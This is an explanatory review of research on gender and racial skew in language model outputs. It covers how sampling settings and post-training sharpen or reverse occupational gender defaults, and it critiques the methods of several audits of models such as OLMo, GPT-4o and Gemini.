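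They repeated this under four sampling settings. One used the model's probabilities unchanged. The others lowered the temperature to 0.7, limited each draw to the 40 most likely tokens, or limited it to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They collected 50 responses for each combination and tested two later versions of the model in the same way, for a total of over three million responses.

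Thaler and colleagues found that occupations with a higher share of female words in Dolma also had a higher share of women in the base model's output. The correlation was strong for every type of prompt and every sampling setting, which agrees with the theory that pretraining copies frequencies.

The output was also more skewed than the data. The stereotype score, the average distance from an even split, rose from 0.25 in Dolma to 0.35 in the base model's responses. That is like a typical split moving from 75/25 to 85/15. A plain average of the scores for the 22 occupational sectors rose less, from 0.20 to 0.26.

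Thaler and colleagues call the amplification slight in their introduction and significant in their results. Their main measure of it is the average change in women's share across occupations, which was −8.5 percentage points for the base model. A fall in women's share is not quite the same as a stronger stereotype. In personal care, for example, women's share fell by 5.6 points, but the sector moved closer to an even split, from a score of 0.08 to 0.02.

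A bigger problem is that they counted the data and the output in different units. The Dolma figures count individual gendered words. In the output, they counted whole responses, and discarded any that mentioned both genders or neither. This can create a skew by itself. Suppose 75 of 100 responses are about men and 25 about women, exactly as in the data. If 20% of the responses about men also mention a woman, and 40% of those about women also mention a man, 60 responses about men and 15 about women remain. Men's share has risen from 75% to 80%, although the model added nothing. (The percentages are invented, and the reverse pattern would lower men's share.)

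The contexts also differ, because the prompts never state the worker's gender but sentences in Dolma can, as in "the female engineer". In the LAION captions, that difference was enough to explain the apparent amplification for engineers.

Some of the rise may come from sampling rather than training. The scores are averages over the four sampling settings, three of which favor likely tokens. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling setting and prompt type together explained only about 2% of the variation in women's share, and concluded that their practical effect was minimal. But most of that variation presumably comes from the very large differences between occupations, so sampling could still have shifted the average by a few points.

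Together, these differences could explain much, and possibly all, of the 8.5 points. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a difference in counting would also affect most sectors. The study is therefore strong evidence that the base model copies the pattern in its data, but only weak evidence that it exaggerates that pattern. A fairer comparison would take passages from Dolma that begin like the prompts, apply the same rule about mentioning one gender, and sample only from the model's unchanged probabilities.

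The two later versions changed much more. Developers made the SFT version by training the base model further on example answers, and the Instruct version by also training it on preferences between answers. Compared with Dolma, women's share was on average 10.5 points higher in the SFT version and 27.1 points higher in the Instruct version. The Instruct version's stereotype score of 0.25 is the same as Dolma's, but only because the score ignores which gender is in the majority. Converting the sector scores into women's shares shows the difference:

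| Sector | Dolma | Base model | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 32% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Management | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Legal | 29% | 22% | 76% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 30% | 81% |

After the additional training, women became the majority in engineering, management and law, while construction and repair stayed mostly male. Of these fields, healthcare still had the highest share of women and construction the lowest. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the training raised the number of women but kept the stereotypical division between care work and manual work. The order changed somewhat, with engineering overtaking management and repair, and the correlation with Dolma was weaker than for the base model.

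Yahia and colleagues found that later training changed stereotypical preferences only slightly. This finding is compatible with a large rise in the number of women in a model's output, because the model can describe more women in every job and still describe relatively more of them as nurses than as builders.

The size of the rise in OLMo 7B is uncertain because the base model and the later versions received different prompts. The base model continued an unfinished sentence, while the later versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". The same model might produce more women when asked for a personal profile than when completing a sentence. The direction of the change is more certain, since *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* also reports more women after each later stage of training in OLMo 3.

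## How sampling settings and post-training turn a majority into a near-certainty

If the training data continued a sentence with "he" 75% of the time, a base model that copied the data perfectly would do the same. Most people never see a base model's output. Developers first train the model further to make it an assistant, and the software that runs the assistant can then use sampling settings to change the probabilities again before each draw. Both steps can sharpen the output, meaning they move probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones. The arithmetic of the sampling settings is simple, and it also describes part of what the further training does.

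### Temperature, top-p and greedy choice

A language model computes a score for every token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written T, divides the scores before this conversion. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at another temperature is

p_T ∝ p^(1/T)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the software rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 75/25 split becomes 0.5625 to 0.0625. That is nine to one, or 90% and 10%.

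| Split at T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 57/43 | 64/36 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 75/25 | 68/32 | 83/17 | 90/10 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 81/19 | 96/4 | 99/1 | 100/0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same result whether that token's probability is 51% or 99%. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities of two options closer together but never reverses their order.

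Top-p sampling ranks tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. With two options, it therefore either removes the less likely one completely or leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If "he" has a probability of 75% and "she" has 25%, setting top-p to 0.7 keeps only "he", while setting it to 0.9 keeps both words at 75/25.

Together, the two settings can remove a word that neither would remove alone. If the software applies temperature first, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 75/25 split into 90/10, and a top-p of 0.9 then removes "she".

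In real sentences, pronouns share the probability with other words, which makes top-p sampling somewhat less likely to exclude the less common pronoun. If "his" has 60%, "her" 20%, and other words the remaining 20%, a top-p of 0.7 keeps both pronouns because "his" alone falls short of the threshold.

### When a name settles the gender

These settings act on one token at a time, and in a story a first name often determines a character's gender. Suppose a model chooses among six male names with a probability of 10% each and two female names with 20% each. At T = 1, men make up 60% of the characters. Greedy choice produces a woman every time, because the two most likely names are both female. At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities add up to 0.06 for the men and 0.08 for the women, so women become the majority at 57%. Sharpening can therefore reverse a gender majority if the minority's probability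 is concentrated on fewer names.

Names in AI fiction are highly concentrated. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Without any attempt to vary the names, a model's most frequent name covered on average more than a fifth of its characters. Ordinary popularity does not explain this. Leo was the most common name in the French stories, at 16.6% of characters, but accounts for only 0.7% of births in the French register. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not reduce the concentration in any of the four model families that allowed the comparison. The study did not record the characters' gender, so it cannot show how often a model's most frequent name changes the balance between men and women.

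In OLMo 3, temperature did affect gender. Gadhia and colleagues generated their stories at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. When the prompt left gender open, each temperature increase of one standard deviation (about 0.3) multiplied the odds that the character was a woman by 0.71. Those odds were therefore about two and a half times as high at 0.2 as at 1.0. This direction would be expected if a woman was already the model's most likely choice for many of the jobs.

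Sampling settings explained little of the variation in gender in OLMo 7B's output, but Thaler and colleagues tried only mild ones. A temperature of 0.7 moves a 75/25 split to 83/17, a top-p of 0.9 does not change it, and a top-k of 40 will usually keep both pronouns. Ordinary sampling settings are therefore unlikely to explain why a model gives every worker in an occupation the same gender, unless its probabilities already strongly favored one gender.

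### What preference training aims for

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many then train it on preferences. Raters (people or other models) compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

In the standard version, developers first fit a reward r that predicts the raters' choices. They then look for the probabilities π that maximize

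average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that appeared in pretraining. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model, but is designed to reach a solution of the same form.

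Comparing two answers, a and b, shows what the formula does to a stereotype:

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the two answers get the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same. Perfect preference training would therefore leave a 75/25 split unchanged if raters had no direct or indirect preference about an engineer's gender.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have an indirect preference, because people tend to favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. To represent the bias, the researchers add a term to the reward:

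r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first part is the real quality of the answer. The second grows with the probability that the earlier model gave to the answer, and α sets how much this familiarity counts. Putting the new reward into the solution turns the familiarity term into a power, since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref^(α/β). For answers of equal quality, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

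This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β), except that the change is part of the model. With α/β = 1, the exponent is 2 and a 75/25 split becomes 90/10. With α/β = 3, the exponent is 4 and the same 75/25 split becomes 99/1. Sampling settings then act on the new probabilities, so running the 90/10 model at a temperature of 0.7 gives 96/4.

The formula compares complete answers, so its effect on gender is harder to predict when the answers are stories. It shifts probability towards the most typical stories, and the share of women then depends on who appears in those. As with names, a group that appears in more of the stories overall could still become less common if each of its stories is individually less likely.

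### Evidence that raters favor familiar text

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers found 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They used two base models to calculate how likely each answer's text was.

Raters tended to find text more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher likelihood. The strength of this tendency, α, was estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in likelihood between two answers rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the more typical answer's chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

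Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be more helpful and easier to predict, so part of α could reflect good writing. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for the sharpened probabilities, because the researchers measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and β varies between training runs. α/β = 1 is therefore only an illustration. Because HelpSteer is a general collection of answers, the result also does not show that raters find a male engineer more familiar or reward that familiarity.

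Language models now often do the rating, and the evidence on whether they favor typical text is mixed. In another test in *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave higher probability to the answer GPT-4 preferred in about 58% to 60% of pairs, but this test did not control for answer quality.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied whether post-training makes a model favor predictable text when it acts as a judge. They tested versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from successive training stages. Every version wrote short stories and chose the better of two stories by the other family. They measured how predictable the stories were by having the other family's base model assign a probability to each token. For OLMo-2, the post-trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base version's stories. For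 Zephyr, they were 24% to 25% less surprising.

The same models' judgments hardly changed, and no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point in the main estimates. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it could not rule out growth of about 5 points for the story pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while Zephyr's showed no clear preference. Typicality bias may therefore be weaker when small models like these replace human raters, but two model families are too few to say much about AI raters in general.

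The timing is a more serious problem for typicality bias as a complete explanation. Almost all of the drop in surprise came during SFT, before either family had trained on preferences, so a bias in the preference data cannot have caused that part of the drop. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review earlier work in which some model families lost the most variety during SFT and others during DPO.

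### Drawing from a 70/30 split

Stories vary in so many ways that the right spread is hard to define. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by stating the target in the prompt. They asked gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1.0, it gave the more probable answer, A, every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

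A higher temperature would not help, because the model scored the favored option 14.75 higher than the other, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, the less likely option would appear about once in 1,600 draws.

When Jang and colleagues asked the same model to state the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always answering A on the 70/30 target scores (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, and a perfect match scores 0. Over five targets, gpt-4o averaged 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the probabilities. Some proposed remedies therefore ask the model for a description. A model could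 likewise report the share of women among engineers accurately and still write about a man every time it is asked for a story about an engineer.

To see where in training the problem arises, they tested OLMo-2 after every stage:

| OLMo-2 version | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

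The average distance also rose from base model to assistant in three other families: from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Public descriptions of the Mistral assistant mention SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which again suggests that preference training isn't the only cause. The base models in these three families weren't reliable either, as every one missed both of the uneven five-option targets by a wide margin.

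The base models and the assistants received different prompts, because a base model needs a few worked examples to answer a question. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with the prompt held fixed. They subtracted the parameters of the OLMo-2 base model from those of its SFT version, then added different multiples of this change to the base model. The distance was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 1.25 times the change. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

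Further training alone did not narrow the models' draws. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of additional tokens but not trained to follow instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. This is strong evidence that training a model to follow instructions narrowed its draws. The separate effects of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning are still unclear, because each OLMo-2 version builds on the one before.

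The effect does not appear in every model. The Llama assistant's distance from the 70/30 target was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model. The newer gpt-5.4 gave the more likely answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found similar variation when they told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options. They ran each of 200 tasks 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and without letting the models reason first. The most frequent answer came up in up to 97% of draws, compared with the 25% expected from an even choice. On a scale from 0 for a fixed answer to 1 for an even spread, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 on the English text tasks and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78.

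Jang and colleagues tested gpt-4o on opinion surveys. They gave it short descriptions of people by race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and asked it to answer as each person would. For 57% of the combinations of person and question that they ran 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time. People who share those six attributes often disagree, so always giving the same answer attributes a group's typical opinion to every member.

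The near-certainty depends partly on how the prompt is worded. In four smaller models, paraphrasing open questions, such as those about a person's occupation or city, usually produced much more varied answers, while changing spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Repeating one prompt 200 times can therefore understate the variety that many users would see, because they would phrase the request differently.

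### Fine-tuning that widens the output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so in theory it should reproduce the proportions in its example answers. Whether it makes a model's output more or less varied therefore depends on how varied those answers are compared with the model's earlier output.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this prediction with real survey responses and computer programs written by people. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which they call a collision. For a 75/25 split it is

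0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

and for 90/10 it is 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by that of the human data gives a ratio, which here is 0.82/0.625 = 1.31. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

Researchers fine-tuned four small assistant models on responses to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human responses, all four models' ratios came close to 1. For the programs, the researchers counted similar answers as partial collisions. The models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1, and fine-tuning moved them towards it.

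They also proved that the gap cannot stay large once a model has learned its target well. If p is the distribution of the human answers and q the model's, then

|collision(p) − collision(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

For a target of 75/25 and a model at 90/10, the divergence is 0.092. Its square root, 0.30, is the limit on the gap, and the actual gap is 0.195. As fine-tuning brings the divergence towards zero, the limit shrinks too.

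These results show that SFT need not make a model repetitive. They are consistent with the OLMo-2 results because Skobelev and colleagues trained their models on samples from the population they wanted to match. Example answers for a general assistant are not meant to match a population, and a collection with one good answer per prompt contains little direct information about how often other good answers should appear.

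OLMo 3 is a less clear exception. Gadhia and colleagues found that its stories became more varied in wording after every stage of post-training, and the probabilities for each next token became slightly more spread out. However, the base model continued the opening of a first-person story, while the later versions were told to write about a worker's skills, background, aspirations, daily life and challenges. Some of the added variety may come from this difference in prompts.

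Like the amplification score, collision cannot show a change in which gender is the default, since 75% men and 75% women both score 0.625.

### A different default in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues looked for such a change in the 9,600 OLMo 3 stories whose prompts left gender open. A classifier labeled each story's main character as male, female or unclear. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories whose prompts stated the gender.

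Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so the effect in percentage points depends on the starting share:

| Women in the base model's stories | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
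|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 25% | 44% | 48% | 51% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |

The table applies the same multiplier to every job, as the statistical model did, but the odds that the person was a woman still varied widely by job. Compared with an artist, the odds were 0.6% as high for a carpenter and more than eight times as high for a secretary. Stating that the person had a university education doubled the odds. Post-training made women more common overall, but carpenters and mechanics were still mostly men.

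The size of the first jump is uncertain because the prompt changed between the base model and the SFT version. The three later versions received the same prompt, so they are easier to compare, but the differences between them are small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily: 1.72 to 3.11 after SFT, 1.65 to 4.65 after preference training, and 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning. There is good evidence of a shift towards women but only weak evidence that it grew at each later stage.

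Gadhia and colleagues conclude that gendered word counts in the supervised fine-tuning data do not account for the result. Across the 2.1 million example conversations, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, about a 52/48 split, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. A model that copied the overall word counts would have changed far less, and one that copied the occupational mentions would probably have moved towards men.

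However, totals for the whole collection may hide the cause. They include conversations about history, code and news, but a request for a story about a fictional worker resembles only a small part of the collection. If the example stories mostly feature women, they could set the default for new stories without much effect on the totals. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Nobody has shown that OLMo 3's female default has a similar source. Checking would mean counting the women and men in the example stories alone, then removing or changing those stories and training the model again.

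The later stages could also shift the default through the reward. In the formula for preference training, a reward advantage for answers about women multiplies their odds by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Raising the odds from 2.31 to 2.77, a factor of 1.2, would take a reward difference of only 0.18β. Raters might prefer a style of story that more often has a woman in it, which could create this difference even if they weren't thinking about gender.

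Post-training can therefore change which group is the majority as well as how large that majority is, and the two changes compound. Suppose 40% of the characters a base model generates for some job are women. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 would reduce that share to 31%. If post-training first multiplies the odds of a woman by 3.14, women become the majority at 68%, and the same sharpening raises their share to 81%.

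## What language models write about people nobody has described

Post-training and sampling can together lead a language model to give almost every worker it writes about in an occupation the same gender. How strong this effect is in released assistants, and which groups gain or lose by it, depend a good deal on what users ask them to write.

Van der Linden and colleagues asked for something like a form. Their prompt requested a profile for a job title "in the United States", and the models had to fill in seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The prompt contained no instruction about balance. For each of 41 occupations, the researchers collected 10,000 profiles apiece from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. (This multiplies out to about 1.27 million profiles, fewer than the 1.5 million they report, but either number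 is far more than the comparison needs.)

### The same worker again and again

They measured variety in two ways. The top-1 share is the proportion of profiles in the most common category, so if 9,000 of 10,000 electricians are men, it is 0.90. Entropy takes every category into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of category i. Entropy is 0 when all profiles fall in one category, 1 when two genders have equal shares, and 2 when four racial groups do. A 90/10 split scores 0.47. With more than two groups, entropy can differ between occupations that have the same top-1 share. An occupation that is 70% White and 30% Black has an entropy of 0.88, while one that is 70% White and 10% each of three other groups has an entropy of 1.36.

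| Model | Median top-1 share, gender | Median top-1 share, race |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-medium | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Real occupations are also quite segregated by gender, with an average gender entropy of 0.66, the same as for an 83/17 split. But GPT-4's profiles averaged 0.30, equivalent to a 95/5 split, and Mistral's averaged 0.15, or 98/2. Gemini's profiles were more varied, at 0.45, although one gender still made up over 90% of them in 20 of the 41 occupations.

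For race, Gemini's average entropy of 1.26 nearly matched the workforce's 1.32. Entropy doesn't depend on which group has which share, so similar values can come from different proportions. Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers of the four models, and 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks were Hispanic.

The default gender sometimes went against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles were of one gender and most real workers were of the other. The majority changed from men to women in 20 of these cases and from women to men in the other seven. All four models made most chefs women (59% to 100%), although only 23% of American chefs are women. Gemini produced ten of the reversals. For example, it made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues link Gemini's reversals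 to Google's earlier tuning for diversity.

Some reversals depart much less from reality than others. Three models made most doctors women, but 46% of American doctors are women. A model that gives every doctor the same gender will be wrong about roughly half of them, whichever gender that is.

### How many White workers are missing

Averaged over occupations and models, the White share of the profiles was 31 percentage points below the official figure and the Black share 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points above, and the Asian share 12 points above. These differences add up to −11 percentage points, but they should add up to about zero if the profiles and the official figures used the same non-overlapping groups.

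The official figures and the models' profiles use different categories. In the official figures, Hispanic ethnicity is separate from race, and most tables count Hispanic people in the racial groups as well as separately, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*. The bureau reports that 89% of Hispanic people in the labor force in 2023 were White, 5% were Black and 1% were Asian. The models gave more than 99% of their profiles only one label.

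Suppose a model reproduced the American workforce exactly, but gave every Hispanic worker the single label "Hispanic". Comparing its profiles with the official shares would still show a large White deficit:

| Group | Official share, 2023 | Same workers with one label each | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76.5% | 59.8% | −16.7 points |
| Black | 12.8% | 11.9% | −0.9 points |
| Asian | 6.9% | 6.7% | −0.2 points |
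| Hispanic | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0 |

The effect in the audit is probably somewhat smaller, because its 41 occupations are not a cross-section of the workforce. If the models' shares add up to about 100%, a total difference of −11 means the official shares for these occupations add up to about 111% on average, compared with 115% for the whole workforce. The average Hispanic share in the audited occupations is therefore probably near 15%, and labeling would account for about 13 of the 31 missing points.

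The models therefore underrepresent White workers who aren't Hispanic by about 18 points. Under the Bureau's own definition, the White deficit would be only about 3 points if 89% of the models' Hispanic profiles, which made up about 32% of the total, also counted as White. The 18-point figure is more useful because a reader can't tell a person's race from a profile marked "Hispanic". Neither calculation supports a deficit of 31 points.

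Labeling explains much less of the other results, including under one point of the Black deficit. The Hispanic comparison is fair because the official share includes Hispanic people of every race. That share is 52% for housekeepers, about 48 points below what the four models produced. Some of the White deficits in single occupations are also far too large for labeling to explain. Only 5.4% of biological scientists are Hispanic, but Mistral's White share for biologists was 84 points too low and its Asian share 87 points too high, so nearly all of its biologists were Asian.

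The finding about multiracial workers has the weakest support. Van der Linden and colleagues report a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity." Among cooks, for example, they say about 33% are multiracial in the official data and practically none are in the profiles. They got the 33% by adding the official shares of cooks who are White (69.1%), Black (17.2%), Asian (7.0%) and Hispanic (39.6%), then subtracting 100. The total exceeds 100% because Hispanic cooks are counted twice, by ethnicity and by race. The Bureau counts people of two or more races separately, as 2% of the labor force, and leaves them out of the single-race groups. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the gap mostly reflects missing combinations of Hispanic ethnicity and race. It is therefore evidence about how the models fill in an ethnicity field, but it reveals very little about how they depict people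 with, say, one Black and one White parent.

### Two answers about women

The gender comparison has no such overlap, but its results also conflict. The profiles modestly overrepresent women in the simple averages but underrepresent them by 6.1 points in the regression that pools all four models.

The regression fits a curve to the occupations:

log[m / (1 − m)] = α + β(b − 0.36)

Here b is women's real share of an occupation and m is their fitted share of the profiles. In the median occupation, b is about 36%, so the last term is zero and m depends only on α. The pooled estimate of α, −0.85, gives m = 30%, which is 6 percentage points below women's real share. The steep slope, β = 13.3, makes the curve S-shaped. The fitted share is 3% for an occupation with 15% women and 91% for one with 60%.

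The average covers all 41 occupations, while the 6.1 points are the curve's height at one place, so the two could have opposite signs and both be correct. But the fitting method probably matters more. For their main analysis, Van der Linden and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the curve. Gemini's robust curve puts women at about 9% in an occupation like engineering, but the model's actual share was 78%. An outlier like this has little effect on the robust fit but counts fully in an average. Since most of the reversals were towards women, discounting outliers mainly discounts surpluses of women.

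The results for individual models support this explanation. At the median occupation, an ordinary regression puts women above their real share in all four models, by about 10 percentage points in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek and by 1 point in Gemini. The robust version still puts women above their real share in the first three, but 7.6 points below it in Gemini. Even the ordinary estimate for Gemini is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 49% women. The safest reading is that women were overrepresented on average, largely because of very large surpluses in a limited number of jobs.

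The same thing happened with Asian workers. The averages show a 12-point surplus, but at the median occupation, the robust fits for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek show an Asian share 3 to 4 points too low. Most of the surplus came from scientific and professional jobs.

### Animals without a gender

Unlike a form with a gender field, the task in *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) did not force models to choose a gender. Six models continued, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The researchers, from the University of Washington, varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results agreed closely with a manual check of 200 stories.

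Only 513 stories, or 2.2%, had a female animal, while 9,673 had a male one. In 38.2% of the stories the animal was "it" or, in two cases, "they", and in another 19% the model repeated a phrase such as "the pig" instead of using a pronoun.

| Author of the stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
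| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models, river stories only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river stories only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The human stories come from an earlier survey of 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine of data journalism. Finkley and colleagues compare them with the models' overall averages and conclude that the models were six times less likely to write a female character. But the survey used only the river setting, so the models' river stories are the fairer comparison. In those stories, the models wrote female animals about a fifth as often as people did, and they wrote male animals less often too. The magazine's readers do not represent the public, let alone children's authors, but that alone is unlikely to explain such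 a wide gap.

The models gave the animal a gender in 34.4% of stories, compared with 53.2% for people, but this more neutral wording does not by itself explain why they wrote so few female animals. They wrote male animals 21% less often than people did and female animals 79% less often, so the male share of gendered animals rose from 75% in the human stories to 92% in the models'.

The change also varied by animal. People used "she" most often for cats, in 16.3% of stories. The gap between models and people in neutral wording was also largest for cats (88.6% for models, 52.7% for people). For dogs, the models were less neutral than people. Bears were female in only eight of 3,400 stories. Temperature and setting made little difference, as one would expect if the models' probabilities were already very lopsided.

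In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The neutral wording may also reflect ordinary English, in which "it" is a common pronoun for an animal. People wrote neutrally about birds in 64% of their stories. Finkley and colleagues also chose animals partly because they expected that developers hadn't trained models for this case. Both ideas could be right if models learned a general habit of neutrality from other cases. Researchers could test Walsh's hypothesis directly with OLMo 3 by giving the same opening to its base model and to each later version.

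### More women in the same order

The main finding reverses when the characters are people with jobs. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening and setting of a story about a character with a given occupation, "including the full name of the main character". They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the character's gender from the name. The inferred gender matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

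Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of a model's characters. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. The models' average share of women was 14 to 29 percentage points higher than the share in the US workforce.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared the order with two others. One came from US workforce data and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed to them. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of occupations and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

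τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the same order. The ten models' average tau was about 0.65 with the stereotype ratings and 0.56 with the workforce. Every model matched the ratings more closely than the workforce.

There is good evidence that the models preserved much of the familiar order, and OLMo 7B's post-training likewise added women while keeping the division between care work and manual work. It is less certain that the models follow stereotypes more than reality, because the difference in tau is modest and the two benchmarks differ in detail. For instance, the stereotype study rated "writer" and "author" separately, but the workforce data combine them. Combining occupations in this way could lower the agreement with the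 workforce ranking even if the models tracked the labor market as well as they tracked stereotypes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training. As evidence, they compare GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model that had no post-training and gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. The models also differ in size, data and age, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The successive versions of OLMo are better evidence for the same conclusion.

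### Why the headlines disagree

Both experiments tested GPT-4o. It wrote about female workers far more often than would be expected from women's share of the labor market, but it wrote about female animals in just 2.8% of stories. Whether GPT-4o favors women or men therefore depends on the task.

One reason is that the tasks allow different answers. A full name usually indicates a gender, and a gender field nearly always does, but an animal can remain "it". The type of character also matters, because developers have had years of published criticism about male doctors and female nurses to respond to, and probably much less about bears. Asking for names can also affect the results, because a model that repeatedly uses a few female names can produce a surplus of women that a prompt without names would not.

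Rewording a question can also change the answer, even when the task stays the same. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models with prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. They wrote versions of each prompt with and without an explicit instruction, and with and without a mention of gender. For example, one prompt asked for the word that comes to mind on hearing the attribute, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind.

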